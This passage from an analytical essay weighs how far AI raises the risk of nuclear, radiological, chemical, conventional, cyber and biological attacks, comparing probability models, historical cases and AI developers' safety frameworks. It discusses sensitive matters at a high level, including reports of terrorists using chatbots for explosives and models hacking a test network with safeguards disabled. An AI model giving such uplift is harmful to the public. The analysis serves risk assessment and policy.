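The model gives each attacker a single level of power, so it leaves out some important differences between them. Zhang's radicalised researcher, for example, would be strong at the steps that take skill but weak at any step that takes money.

### Twenty barriers or four routes

Righetti cites John Mueller and Matthew Bunn, who both write on nuclear terrorism, as an example of how widely experts' conclusions can differ even when their models are similar. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), Mueller, a political scientist, argued that terrorists face so many organisational and technical hurdles that their chance of building or acquiring an atomic bomb is "vanishingly small". Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, traces part of the argument to the security analyst Michael Levi. In this argument, a terrorist group would have to complete 20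 steps, and failure at any one would end the plot. The group might manage any single step, but completing all of them would be close to impossible.

If a group had an even chance of getting past each of 20 barriers, it would get past all of them about once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each, it would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts. That is close to the lowest estimate in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017), which is one in three billion and comes from a 2008 conference paper by Mueller. Downes and Hobbs list it as a yearly probability, although multiplying the chances of getting past each barrier gives the probability for a single attempt.

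Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, got a much higher result. In his numerical example, two groups each have a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, so the world sees about six attempts in a decade. A group can try to get a weapon or its material by theft (with or without inside help), by illegal purchase, or from a state. Weighted by how often groups would choose each of the four routes, the chance of acquisition is 20%. The group then has a 40% chance of ending up with a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. This gives:

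> 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or 5.6% per attempt

At 0.6 attempts a year, that comes to 3.4% a year and 29% over a decade. (One of Bunn's printed equations has 0.5 where his list of values has 0.05, but the result is correct for 0.05.)

Bunn's 5.6% is nearly 60,000 times the one-in-a-million figure. Much of the gap comes from how many steps each argument divides the task into. For 20 barriers to produce Bunn's result, a group would need about an 87% chance at each. 50% and 87% are hard to tell apart for a task that nobody has seen terrorists attempt, but the difference compounds over 20 barriers.

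Being able to retry also greatly improves a group's odds. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting past each barrier on any one try, but can make three independent tries. It then has an 87.5% chance of getting past each barrier and about a 7% chance of getting past all 20, slightly above Bunn's figure. Some failures would end the plot, such as the police arresting everyone, but a group that spoils a component or fails to recruit an engineer can often try again.

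The coin-toss calculation also treats the barriers as independent, but some groups are much more competent than others, and a group that has passed 12 barriers is probably one of the competent ones. Suppose one group in 100 has a 90% chance at every barrier and the rest have slightly under 50%, so that the average at each barrier is still 50%. The competent group has a 12% chance of passing all 20 barriers. A group picked at random therefore has about a 1 in 800 chance, more than 1,000 times what the coin-toss calculation gives. An analyst can still multiply the chances, but each must be the chance of passing a barrier for groups that have passed all the earlier ones. Sandberg and Nelson's model partly avoids this problem because it treats the steps as independent only for an attacker of a given power.

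Alternative routes help a group because it needs only one of them to work. In Bunn's example, a group chooses one of four routes for each attempt, with chances of success between 5% and 30%. If it could try all four in turn, and failure on one did not affect the others, its chance of acquisition would be 57% instead of 20%. Each added barrier on a route lowers the attacker's chance, but an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the danger if there are others.

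The gap between a low yearly risk and a high one grows in absolute terms over time. A 2018 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, cites the investor Warren Buffett, who wouldn't let his companies insure against nuclear terrorism. He argued that a 10% yearly chance of an attack would make one almost certain over 50 years. At Bunn's 3.4% a year, the chance over 50 years is 82%. At one in a million a year, it is only one in 20,000.

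### How much the nuclear estimates are worth

Bunn had limited evidence for his numbers. He knew of between three and six acquisition attempts over 15 years. If those were all the attempts, each group made one in about 10% to 20% of years. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using 15% instead would lower his ten-year result from 29% to about 16%. He also conceded that his estimate of the chance that an illegal purchase would succeed might be too high, since none of the known cases of stolen material had come close to a sale to a real buyer.

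No terrorist group has detonated a nuclear weapon in the 20 years since he wrote. Even if the risk were 3.4% a year, there would be about an even chance of seeing no detonation in that time, so this counts only slightly against his estimate. Governments have also spent billions of dollars on nuclear security since then. The true risk may well be far below his estimate, but the analogy to 20 coin tosses is a poor reason to think so, because it ignores that groups can try again after a failure and treats every group as average.

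*A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, an article in the *Brown Journal of World Affairs*, disputes Mueller on different grounds, arguing that the consequences of an attack would be so overwhelming that it makes relatively little difference to policy whether the likelihood is 1% or 20%. Bunn's figures give this some support. He put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% chance over a decade means an expected loss of $40 billion. But the argument doesn't extend to odds as low as Mueller's. Six attempts in a decade, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, would mean an expected loss of about $24 million, so policymakers can't ignore the difference between 1% and almost nothing as safely as the difference between 1% and 20%.

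Downes and Hobbs found estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism that ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. An insurer can work out the accident risk of young drivers from past crashes, but there are no past nuclear terrorist attacks to count. The estimates therefore express degrees of belief, and two analysts can disagree completely even if each is consistent. Downes and Hobbs consider such numbers misleading and would abandon them, using the models instead to find disagreements that deserve more research.

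That criticism of the headline figures seems right, but the arithmetic can still be useful. Bunn thought nobody could reliably calculate the size of the risk, and he offered the model partly as a way to compare policies. In one of his examples, better security halves the chance of theft, makes illegal purchase less likely to succeed, and discourages some groups from trying. The ten-year risk then falls from 29% to 14%. Even a reader who thinks 29% is wildly too high can learn that security at the source lowers several of the model's inputs at once.

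### If nuclear weapons had been easy

All these estimates assume that bomb material is hard to get. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if it weren't. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's alternative history, a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

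Szilard would have had no good way to keep the discovery secret. He would have had to tell other physicists why they shouldn't publish, which would have spread the idea further. If the US government had closed every physics department, the students would have wondered what the dangerous secret was, and some would have worked it out. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Even the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic includes harsh punishments, constant police raids and abandoned cities.

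When a weapon is easy to make, a few people who want a disaster can cause one. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small number of actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Nuclear bombs are too hard for these people to make. If anyone could make one in an afternoon with glass and a battery, a tiny fraction of a very large population would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities. Treaties have helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states, but no treaty could have stopped people from making a bomb that simple.

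Bostrom also varied the difficulty. In his "moderately easy nukes" case, five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky and fairly small bomb, and he thinks most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team can make a biological agent in a year, and a single release kills billions. Civilisation would probably last only a few years in that case. The number of attempts and the chance of success could be the same in both cases, but each success does so much more harm in the second that one is enough to devastate civilisation.

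He uses these cases to introduce the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, roughly the claim that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people establish extraordinary preventive policing or global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The thought experiment can't settle that, and it can't be used to predict how hard any real weapon will be to make in ten years. But it shows that the world's safety from nuclear terrorism has depended partly on a lucky fact of physics, and other dangerous technologies may not have a similar obstacle.

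### Switching to another weapon

How hard a weapon is to make is a less reliable guide to the risk of misuse when attackers can choose between weapons. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports on interviews with biosecurity professionals. She writes that people who want to cause harm try to pick the tool most likely to achieve their goal, which is almost always something cheaper and more predictable than a biological weapon. AI can make biological weapons easier to build, but it also helps with planning an ordinary bombing or a cyberattack, so the attacker's choice may not change.

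Her argument depends on AI helping with every weapon to a similar degree. Suppose weapons A and B would each kill 20,000 people if they worked, and an ordinary bomb has a 50% chance of killing 20. Without AI, an attempt with the bomb kills ten people on average, compared with 0.4 for weapon A and one for weapon B. Now suppose AI makes the bomb certain to work, so that it kills 20 people, and raises the average to ten for weapon A and 5,000 for weapon B. A group that cared only about the number of deaths would still choose the bomb over weapon A, but would now choose weapon B over the bomb.

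Most violent groups care about other things too, as Byman and Subrahmanian pointed out, and few would accept a three-in-four chance of failure after months of work. But a weapon that becomes easier to make can attract the people who want mass death even if other weapons are still easier.

Attackers may also change tactics when defences improve. Bunn warned that they might recruit more people or buy better weapons instead of giving up. Suppose, using his numbers, that guards completely close a route that works 20% of the time, and every group that would have used it switches to one that works 30% of the time. The chance of success per attempt then rises from 5.6% to about 6.2%. In practice, these groups might give up, or might already have chosen the better route, but a defender still can't simply subtract the risk of each closed route from the total.

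By making a deadly weapon harder to build, a government can prevent most of the harm even if a group switches to another weapon and attacks anyway. For example, a group that finds it too hard to build a weapon that could kill 100,000 people may use rifles instead and kill 20.

### Routes that nobody has thought of

A risk chain includes only the steps that somebody has written down. The cap on weapon A lasts only as long as every version needs the scarce material. If an AI system found a substitute, or a different way to cause the same damage, the 0.001 in the table would no longer limit the risk from weapon A. Such a discovery could turn a weapon like A into one like B, and the record of past attacks would not show the change.

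*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the central problem in estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI is that analysts may not have thought of the events whose probability they need to estimate. With a new drug, doctors know what liver damage looks like and can ask how often the drug causes it. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. People who infer future risks only from past experience overlook the other two groups.

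Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team should keep writing detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to work independently so that the writers' enthusiasm for a story doesn't influence the underwriters' estimates. They also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague threat may look less likely once someone has to explain how it would happen.

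The method can identify events that nobody had imagined, but nobody can know how many remain. A low estimate based on today's risk chains is therefore more reliable for next year than for ten years from now.

### One success can outweigh many failures

Very unlikely attacks can still account for most of the expected harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, draws on earlier studies of attacks with chemical and biological weapons, which found that an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times rarer. For every 100 attacks that kill ten people (1,000 deaths in total), there would be about 32 that kill 100 (3,200 deaths) and ten that kill 1,000 (10,000 deaths). If the pattern continued, very rare catastrophes would cause more deaths on average than all the familiar attacks together.

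The pattern may not hold for attacks that kill billions. The paper calls its own extension to that scale "naive", since there is no record of such attacks, and a weapon that can kill a billion people may require something quite different from one that can kill a thousand. But for the same reason, a long run of small or failed attacks is weak evidence that the worst attack would also be small.

This reasoning is also easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined disaster can make a tiny probability look alarming. If an analyst guesses that there is a one-in-a-billion chance each year of eight billion deaths, the expected toll is eight deaths a year, but that figure is no more reliable than the guess.

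## How do nuclear, chemical, conventional and cyber weapons compare?

Nuclear weapons are the closest real equivalent of the invented weapon A, which needs a material that almost nobody can get. Cyberattacks need hardly any material, and chemical and conventional weapons fall in between. Biological weapons may be the closest match for weapon B, but they raise enough questions to need separate treatment.

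### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as *fissile material*. Making either takes a large industrial plant, which a terrorist group could hardly build in secret, and the states that own such material guard it closely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) therefore names access to material, rather than knowledge, as the main obstacle for a malicious actor. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it based the paper on workshops with nuclear security experts.

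After the Second World War, many people thought the bomb's design was the secret that mattered. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing this in 1964 with the "Nth Country Experiment", named after the worry that an unknown number of countries would get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair later left. They could use the laboratory's computers but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reaction would give away a secret.

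The physicists finished their design after about three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. After their final briefing at Livermore, a senior colleague, James Frank, told them their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Wellerstein (2012) argues in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the released report doesn't show the physicists' design would have worked, although people often cite the experiment as proof that designing a bomb is easy. Censors removed most of the technical evaluation. In what remains, the reviewers say that Livermore's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected size of the explosion seems unwarranted.

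The National Security Archive has since published a document that weakens this objection a little, because it contains an official statement that the experiment succeeded. But the statement comes from Frank, who was also the source of the remark about the bang, so it adds less than a second opinion would. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and put Livermore's three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

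Whether or not the design would have worked, the physicists never had to obtain any plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. (Today's equivalents would be roughly ten times as high.)

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge, which written records don't capture. They argue that if a whole generation of designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the original work.

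Their evidence includes the first Soviet bomb, which they discuss in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. British scientists also took longer than the Americans, even though several of them had worked on the American bomb.

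The Soviet case doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skills, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry amid the damage of the war. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes a cleaner case. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything that the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials, which a terrorist group would have no reason to do.

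A terrorist group could also accept a much less effective weapon. Wellerstein points out that the Nth Country physicists were aiming for an explosion big enough to matter to an army, whereas a far smaller one would satisfy a terrorist. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their research does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

The experiment and the history lead to different conclusions about how far a good library would take a bomb-maker, but a group without fissile material can't make a bomb. An AI model that taught such a group everything about design would help with steps the group will probably never reach. If the group did reach them, the result could be far worse than any terrorist attack so far. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 80,000 people almost at once.

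AI could matter more if it helped someone get nuclear material. The experts at the Frontier Model Forum workshops considered theft of this material and sabotage of a nuclear facility the most severe outcomes. They thought AI could in theory help attackers piece together scattered public information, plan an operation or deceive staff. Nuclear operators protect their sites with several independent layers of security, which are strictest around the most dangerous material. AI doesn't remove guards or locked vaults, but operators also rely on attackers not knowing how a site works. The civilian nuclear industry has published a good deal about itself, which was less risky when people had to request each document and read it themselves.

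States, by contrast, can build the plants. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a state's programme but will cause more early failures, higher costs and delays. He cites, with some caution, news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon.

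Such delays give other governments time to find out and respond with inspections, export controls, sanctions or threats. Even South Africa's small covert programme was well known to American intelligence, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. If AI shortened a state's years of trial and error, it would also shorten this warning time. That seems a more realistic nuclear danger from AI than a terrorist using a chatbot, though an AI company would find it hard to detect, since a government may have its own models.

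A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It is simpler to design than a nuclear weapon, and its material is in much wider civilian use than fissile material. The main difficulty is obtaining a strong enough source and handling it without being caught or badly injured. AI could help with planning, but not much with obtaining or handling the source. An attack would probably kill few people, though it might cause panic and make part of a city unusable for a long time. Governments defend against it by securing radioactive sources, looking for smuggled ones and preparing to clean up. No terrorist group has yet carried out a successful dirty bomb attack.

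### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons don't require the kind of industry that nuclear weapons do, and some trained chemists could make a small amount of poison. It is much harder to make a large amount of good quality, spread it to many people, and keep the project secret for long enough. Aum Shinrikyo had trouble with all three, even though it had advantages that few groups will ever have.

Besides its money and trained scientists, the cult had thousands of members, land and buildings. The Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalypse was coming, and the cult built a plant meant to produce about 70 tons of sarin, though it never went into full production.

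In June 1994, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, mainly to kill judges who were due to rule against the cult in a land dispute. Eight people died, but the judges survived.

On New Year's Day 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found suspicious chemical traces near one of Aum's compounds. Alarmed, the cult's leaders got rid of most of their stock. In March, expecting a police raid, they had a new batch made in a hurry. Its quality was poor, and the attackers had only a crude way of spreading it. The attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, and the police raided the cult two days later.

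By the estimates Zhang cites, Aum spent about 75 times as much on sarin as the September 11 hijackers spent on an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. This was a very poor use of money for a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible.

A good AI model could have helped Aum with some of its difficulties, such as working out why a process kept failing. Byman and Subrahmanian warn in a CSIS brief that generative AI could greatly reduce the time needed to design deadly chemical agents, but Aum already knew of an agent that was deadly enough. It lacked a working factory and a few more months of secrecy. A model might have given useful advice about the factory, and faster progress would have left less time for anyone to notice, but the model couldn't have kept traces of the work out of the soil.

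The story is not entirely reassuring, because Aum might have attacked with a larger and better stock if the newspaper hadn't printed its report.

Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so an attacker who wants many more victims has to make and deliver much more of the agent. States can do this, as Iraq's air force did in 1988 when it killed several thousand people in the town of Halabja. For terrorists, production and delivery are serious obstacles, and governments make both harder by controlling ingredients and inspecting chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Emergency services can also save many victims if they recognise the poison quickly. Byman and Subrahmanian warn against overconfidence in the treaty. Its inspectors can check a declared factory much more easily than they can find an undeclared site in a rented building.

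### Conventional weapons

Guns and explosives require much less skill than nuclear or chemical weapons, and in many countries people can get them fairly easily. The hardest part is usually finding people who are willing to attack, competent enough to succeed and careful enough not to be caught first. Small improvements in planning could matter more often here than with other weapons, because conventional attacks are so common.

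Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article from September 2026, argues that AI developers have concentrated on the worst weapons and neglected the likeliest ones. Its writer, Ryan Brobst, works on military affairs at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons, and Brobst lists signs that they have begun to use AI:

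- The Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters and trains people in person. Its members have asked AI for help with homemade bombs and with remote-controlled vehicles to deliver them.
- Boko Haram, an extremist group based in Nigeria, has used AI to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices, according to a study that Brobst cites.
- A man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT. Law enforcement described it as the first known case in which someone used the chatbot to build an explosive device.
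- A school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack in February 2026.

These cases show that violent people use AI, but not how much it helped them. The Las Vegas bomber already had military training as a serving special forces soldier, and he was the only person who died.

Brobst compares similar attacks to show how much a better plan might matter. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people by Brobst's count, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The shooting in San Bernardino killed 14, and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris killed 130. Brobst attributes the difference in each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

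This is plausible for the two bombings. It is less plausible for the shootings, because a married couple carried out the attack in San Bernardino, while the Islamic State sent an organised team to Paris that included men who had fought in Syria. A chatbot can help two people make a better plan, but it can't give them a team of ten.

Brobst's most convincing example is a hypothetical one in which militants in Africa ambush a Russian convoy and capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. They use AI to translate the manual and a training video into their own language, learn to use the gun, and capture more weapons with it. The militants already have the gun, the ammunition and the will to fight, so AI removes the main remaining obstacle, which is that they don't know how to use the gun. The same would apply to tanks and anti-aircraft weapons, which the Islamic State captured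 in large numbers in 2014 and 2015.

Brobst wants developers to take conventional weapons about as seriously as CBRN weapons, hire conventional weapons specialists, work with police to find suspicious accounts, and restrict help with weapons manuals and spare parts.

The main objection, raised earlier, is that rare attacks with very many victims may account for most of the expected harm. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI raises that toll by 10%, or 800 deaths. If AI also raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by one in 10,000, that adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year from deliberately started epidemics. AI would have to raise the conventional toll from 8,000 to 20,000 to match that.

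Byman and Subrahmanian make the same basic point about biological weapons in the CSIS brief, though not in reply to Brobst: "Small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance." The objection's weakness is that people can count the victims of bombings, whereas Righetti's figure depends on several guesses. If the true increase is a tenth of his estimate, a 15% rise in conventional deaths would be just as bad.

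The objection is strong for biological weapons, which can kill people far from the original attack, but weaker for chemical weapons, since many bombs have killed more people than Aum did in Tokyo. A developer that ranks weapons by expected harm may have good reason to put biological weapons first, but it's less clear why it should put chemical weapons far above explosives.

Safeguards also frustrate more innocent users when the dangerous request looks ordinary, because many people have harmless reasons to translate a technical manual or plan a route. Brobst's proposal to look for suspicious accounts may therefore work better than a longer list of forbidden questions. Most of the defence against conventional attacks will still come from police work, gun and explosives controls, and security at likely targets.

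### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack takes mostly knowledge, plus computers and an internet connection. An AI system can find the weaknesses, write the tools, run them and try again when something fails. Failure is also less serious for the attacker. A terrorist whose bomb doesn't explode may go to prison, but a hacker whose program doesn't work can often correct it and run it again a minute later.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the top level on the company's own scale.

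In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reported that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was hardened, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in, so both models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April. AISI says the December result supports OpenAI's "critical" rating for both models.

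The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched the models' safeguards off, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. In a real company, somebody might notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected machines. A criminal would also need a way to use such a model without its safeguards.

But at such a low cost, an attacker could afford to fail often. If each attempt cost $168 and active defenders stopped 99 out of 100, an attacker could expect one success for about $17,000. We can't tell from AISI's test whether the real success rate would be one in 100 or one in 10,000. The test does show that a lack of expert hackers will no longer hold back anyone who can use such a model freely.

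Defenders can use the same models, and one repair can protect millions of machines. In October 2026, security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, after audits with OpenAI and Google models. The fixes came out on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

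By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, as SC Media UK noted in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a short time, and a careful intruder may stay hidden for months. Still, the episode counts against the idea that a widespread flaw must lead to disaster within days once attackers have capable AI. Defending against the flaw was disruptive, though, because some organisations had to restrict their own websites that week.

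It is hard to kill many people with a cyberattack alone. Most cyberattacks steal money or data, or stop computers from working. To cause mass deaths, attackers would have to disable something people need to stay alive, such as power, water or hospital care, and keep it disabled while engineers tried to repair it. When hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand.

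The three-week winter blackout in the earlier example could kill many people, especially if heating and hospitals failed together. AI makes such a blackout more plausible because it could attack dozens of power companies at once, and there may be only enough repair crews for a few. But each company has different equipment, and causing lasting physical damage is harder than getting into a network. The same attack is much more dangerous if a company can no longer run its grid by hand.

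*Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that even the worst cyberattack on society would not come close to causing human extinction. It attributes the existential danger mainly to attacks that give someone access to other weapons, for instance by triggering a nuclear launch or revealing information that helps with a biological weapon. The conclusion about extinction seems right, but a cyberattack could still kill thousands of people.

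### How developers rank these weapons

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list which capabilities would lead them to add protections. The frameworks show which weapons the companies worry about most. Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in the frameworks of two of the three largest companies.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, put all CBRN threats in one tracked category. The April 2025 revision kept biological and chemical capabilities, along with cybersecurity, in the tracked categories but moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the "Research Categories". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

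The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists those criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. A nuclear explosion is severe and irreversible, so OpenAI presumably doubted whether AI makes one more likely, whether anyone can measure the effect, or whether the risk is new. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, still covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon, alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control.

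Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a group. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known types of these weapons. The other covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

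The policy gives no reason for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons, and it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other concerns elsewhere, including in its rules for users, so these omissions don't mean that it lets people use its models for such weapons or attacks.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones (CBRN) under one "critical capability level". A model reaches this level if it would help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also tracks a lower level of CBRN help that could lead to significant but not severe harm. Cyberattacks have their own critical level but no lower one. Google recommends the same protection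 against theft for models that reach either critical level. It says defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, while automated defence and changes in society could limit the damage if a model with dangerous cyber skills leaked.

| Weapon | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Two thresholds | Shared CBRN levels |
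| Nuclear and radiological | Research only | No threshold | Shared CBRN levels |
| Cyber | Tracked | No threshold | Own critical level |
| Conventional | No category | No threshold | No category |

The Frontier Model Forum gives the fullest explanation of why nuclear weapons might rank lower. Physical barriers and mature security already greatly reduce the risk. Much of the information needed for a realistic test is classified, so an AI company can't easily measure how much its model adds to the risk. The Forum suggests that strengthening nuclear sites may be better than concentrating on the models.

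Strong physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material, are a good reason to worry less about terrorists. Classified information only makes it harder for a company to know whether it should worry. Both points apply less to states, which can make their own fissile material and already have access to their own secrets.

None of the three frameworks has a category for conventional weapons, which fits Brobst's complaint that developers do relatively little about them. Anthropic has still banned users who were developing missiles and drones, but it has no published threshold for when such work would be dangerous enough to require stronger protections.

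The next table compares the weapons for a small group without a state behind it.

| Weapon | Limiting step | What AI can add | Harm from one success | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Getting fissile material | Design help, which comes too late in the chain; some help with planning a theft | Tens of thousands of deaths or more | Guarded material, layered security, intelligence |
| Radiological | Getting and handling a strong source | Planning | Probably few deaths, but costly contamination | Secured sources, detection, clean-up |
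| Chemical | Making enough, spreading it and staying hidden | Troubleshooting and planning | 14 deaths in the Tokyo attack; potentially many more | Controlled ingredients, inspections, emergency care |
| Conventional | Finding willing and competent attackers who avoid arrest | Planning, translation, repairs | Usually a few deaths, sometimes hundreds | Police work, weapons controls, protected targets |
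| Cyber | Getting past active defenders and, for mass deaths, keeping vital services down | Nearly all of the technical work | Usually money or data; many deaths if vital services fail for long | Rapid repairs, monitoring, backups, manual control |

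## How far does AI lower the difficulty of making a biological weapon?

Biology is central to the debate about misuse because biological weapons look more like the invented weapon B than nuclear weapons do, in that the skill is harder to get than the materials. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that governments can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material. Biological threats start from materials that are abundant in nature, and people with modest resources can get the laboratory equipment. Skill is therefore one of the main remaining barriers, and AI might be able to teach it.

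A contagious agent can also spread by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to make or deliver more of it to reach more people, as they would with a chemical weapon. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home.

Anthropic, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), says that advances in biotechnology have made materials easier to get, which weakens a barrier that used to protect people without any effort on their part. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots.) Anthropic still describes an AI-assisted biological attack as unlikely, but says the consequences would be very severe.

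### The practitioners' case

The biosecurity professionals whom Olvera interviewed, some with decades of laboratory experience, were less worried than many participants in the public debate. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make and poorly suited to most aims. An attacker can't control when a virus will spread or whom it will infect, and a government that vaccinated its own people beforehand would reveal its plans. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 anthrax letters, which Bruce Ivins seems to have sent.

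These drawbacks matter to anyone with a particular target or a population to protect, but much less to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Amodei's argument about motive therefore concentrates on such people, whose main obstacle is the difficulty of making the weapon.

Olvera accepts that AI makes some of the work easier and cheaper, including planning and reading scientific papers. She expects robots and automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. But she thinks the people who understand the risk best mostly work in laboratories and government and don't write about it publicly, while advocacy organisations have an incentive to dwell on the worst case. She may be right about the incentives. However, these practitioners gained most of their experience before capable AI models existed. Their experience shows how hard the work has been, but how much AI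 changes that still has to be measured.

### Thousands of people, or a few dozen

Olvera asked two experts how many Americans already have the skill and access to make a dangerous virus. Their answers differ enormously.

Matt Sharkey, of the research organisation RAND, estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of about 100,000 academic biologists have the basic technique and the right equipment. He estimated that about a third of those, or 6,000 to 10,000 people, could work out the method from published papers. Including private companies could make the total 1.5 to 3 times as high, or up to 30,000.

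Michael Montague, of the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and scientists in industry. He then applied three filters:

- One person in ten has the know-how for a particularly difficult step.
- One laboratory in ten has the right equipment.
- One person in 100 can use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take.

Together, these filters leave only 40 to 70 people.

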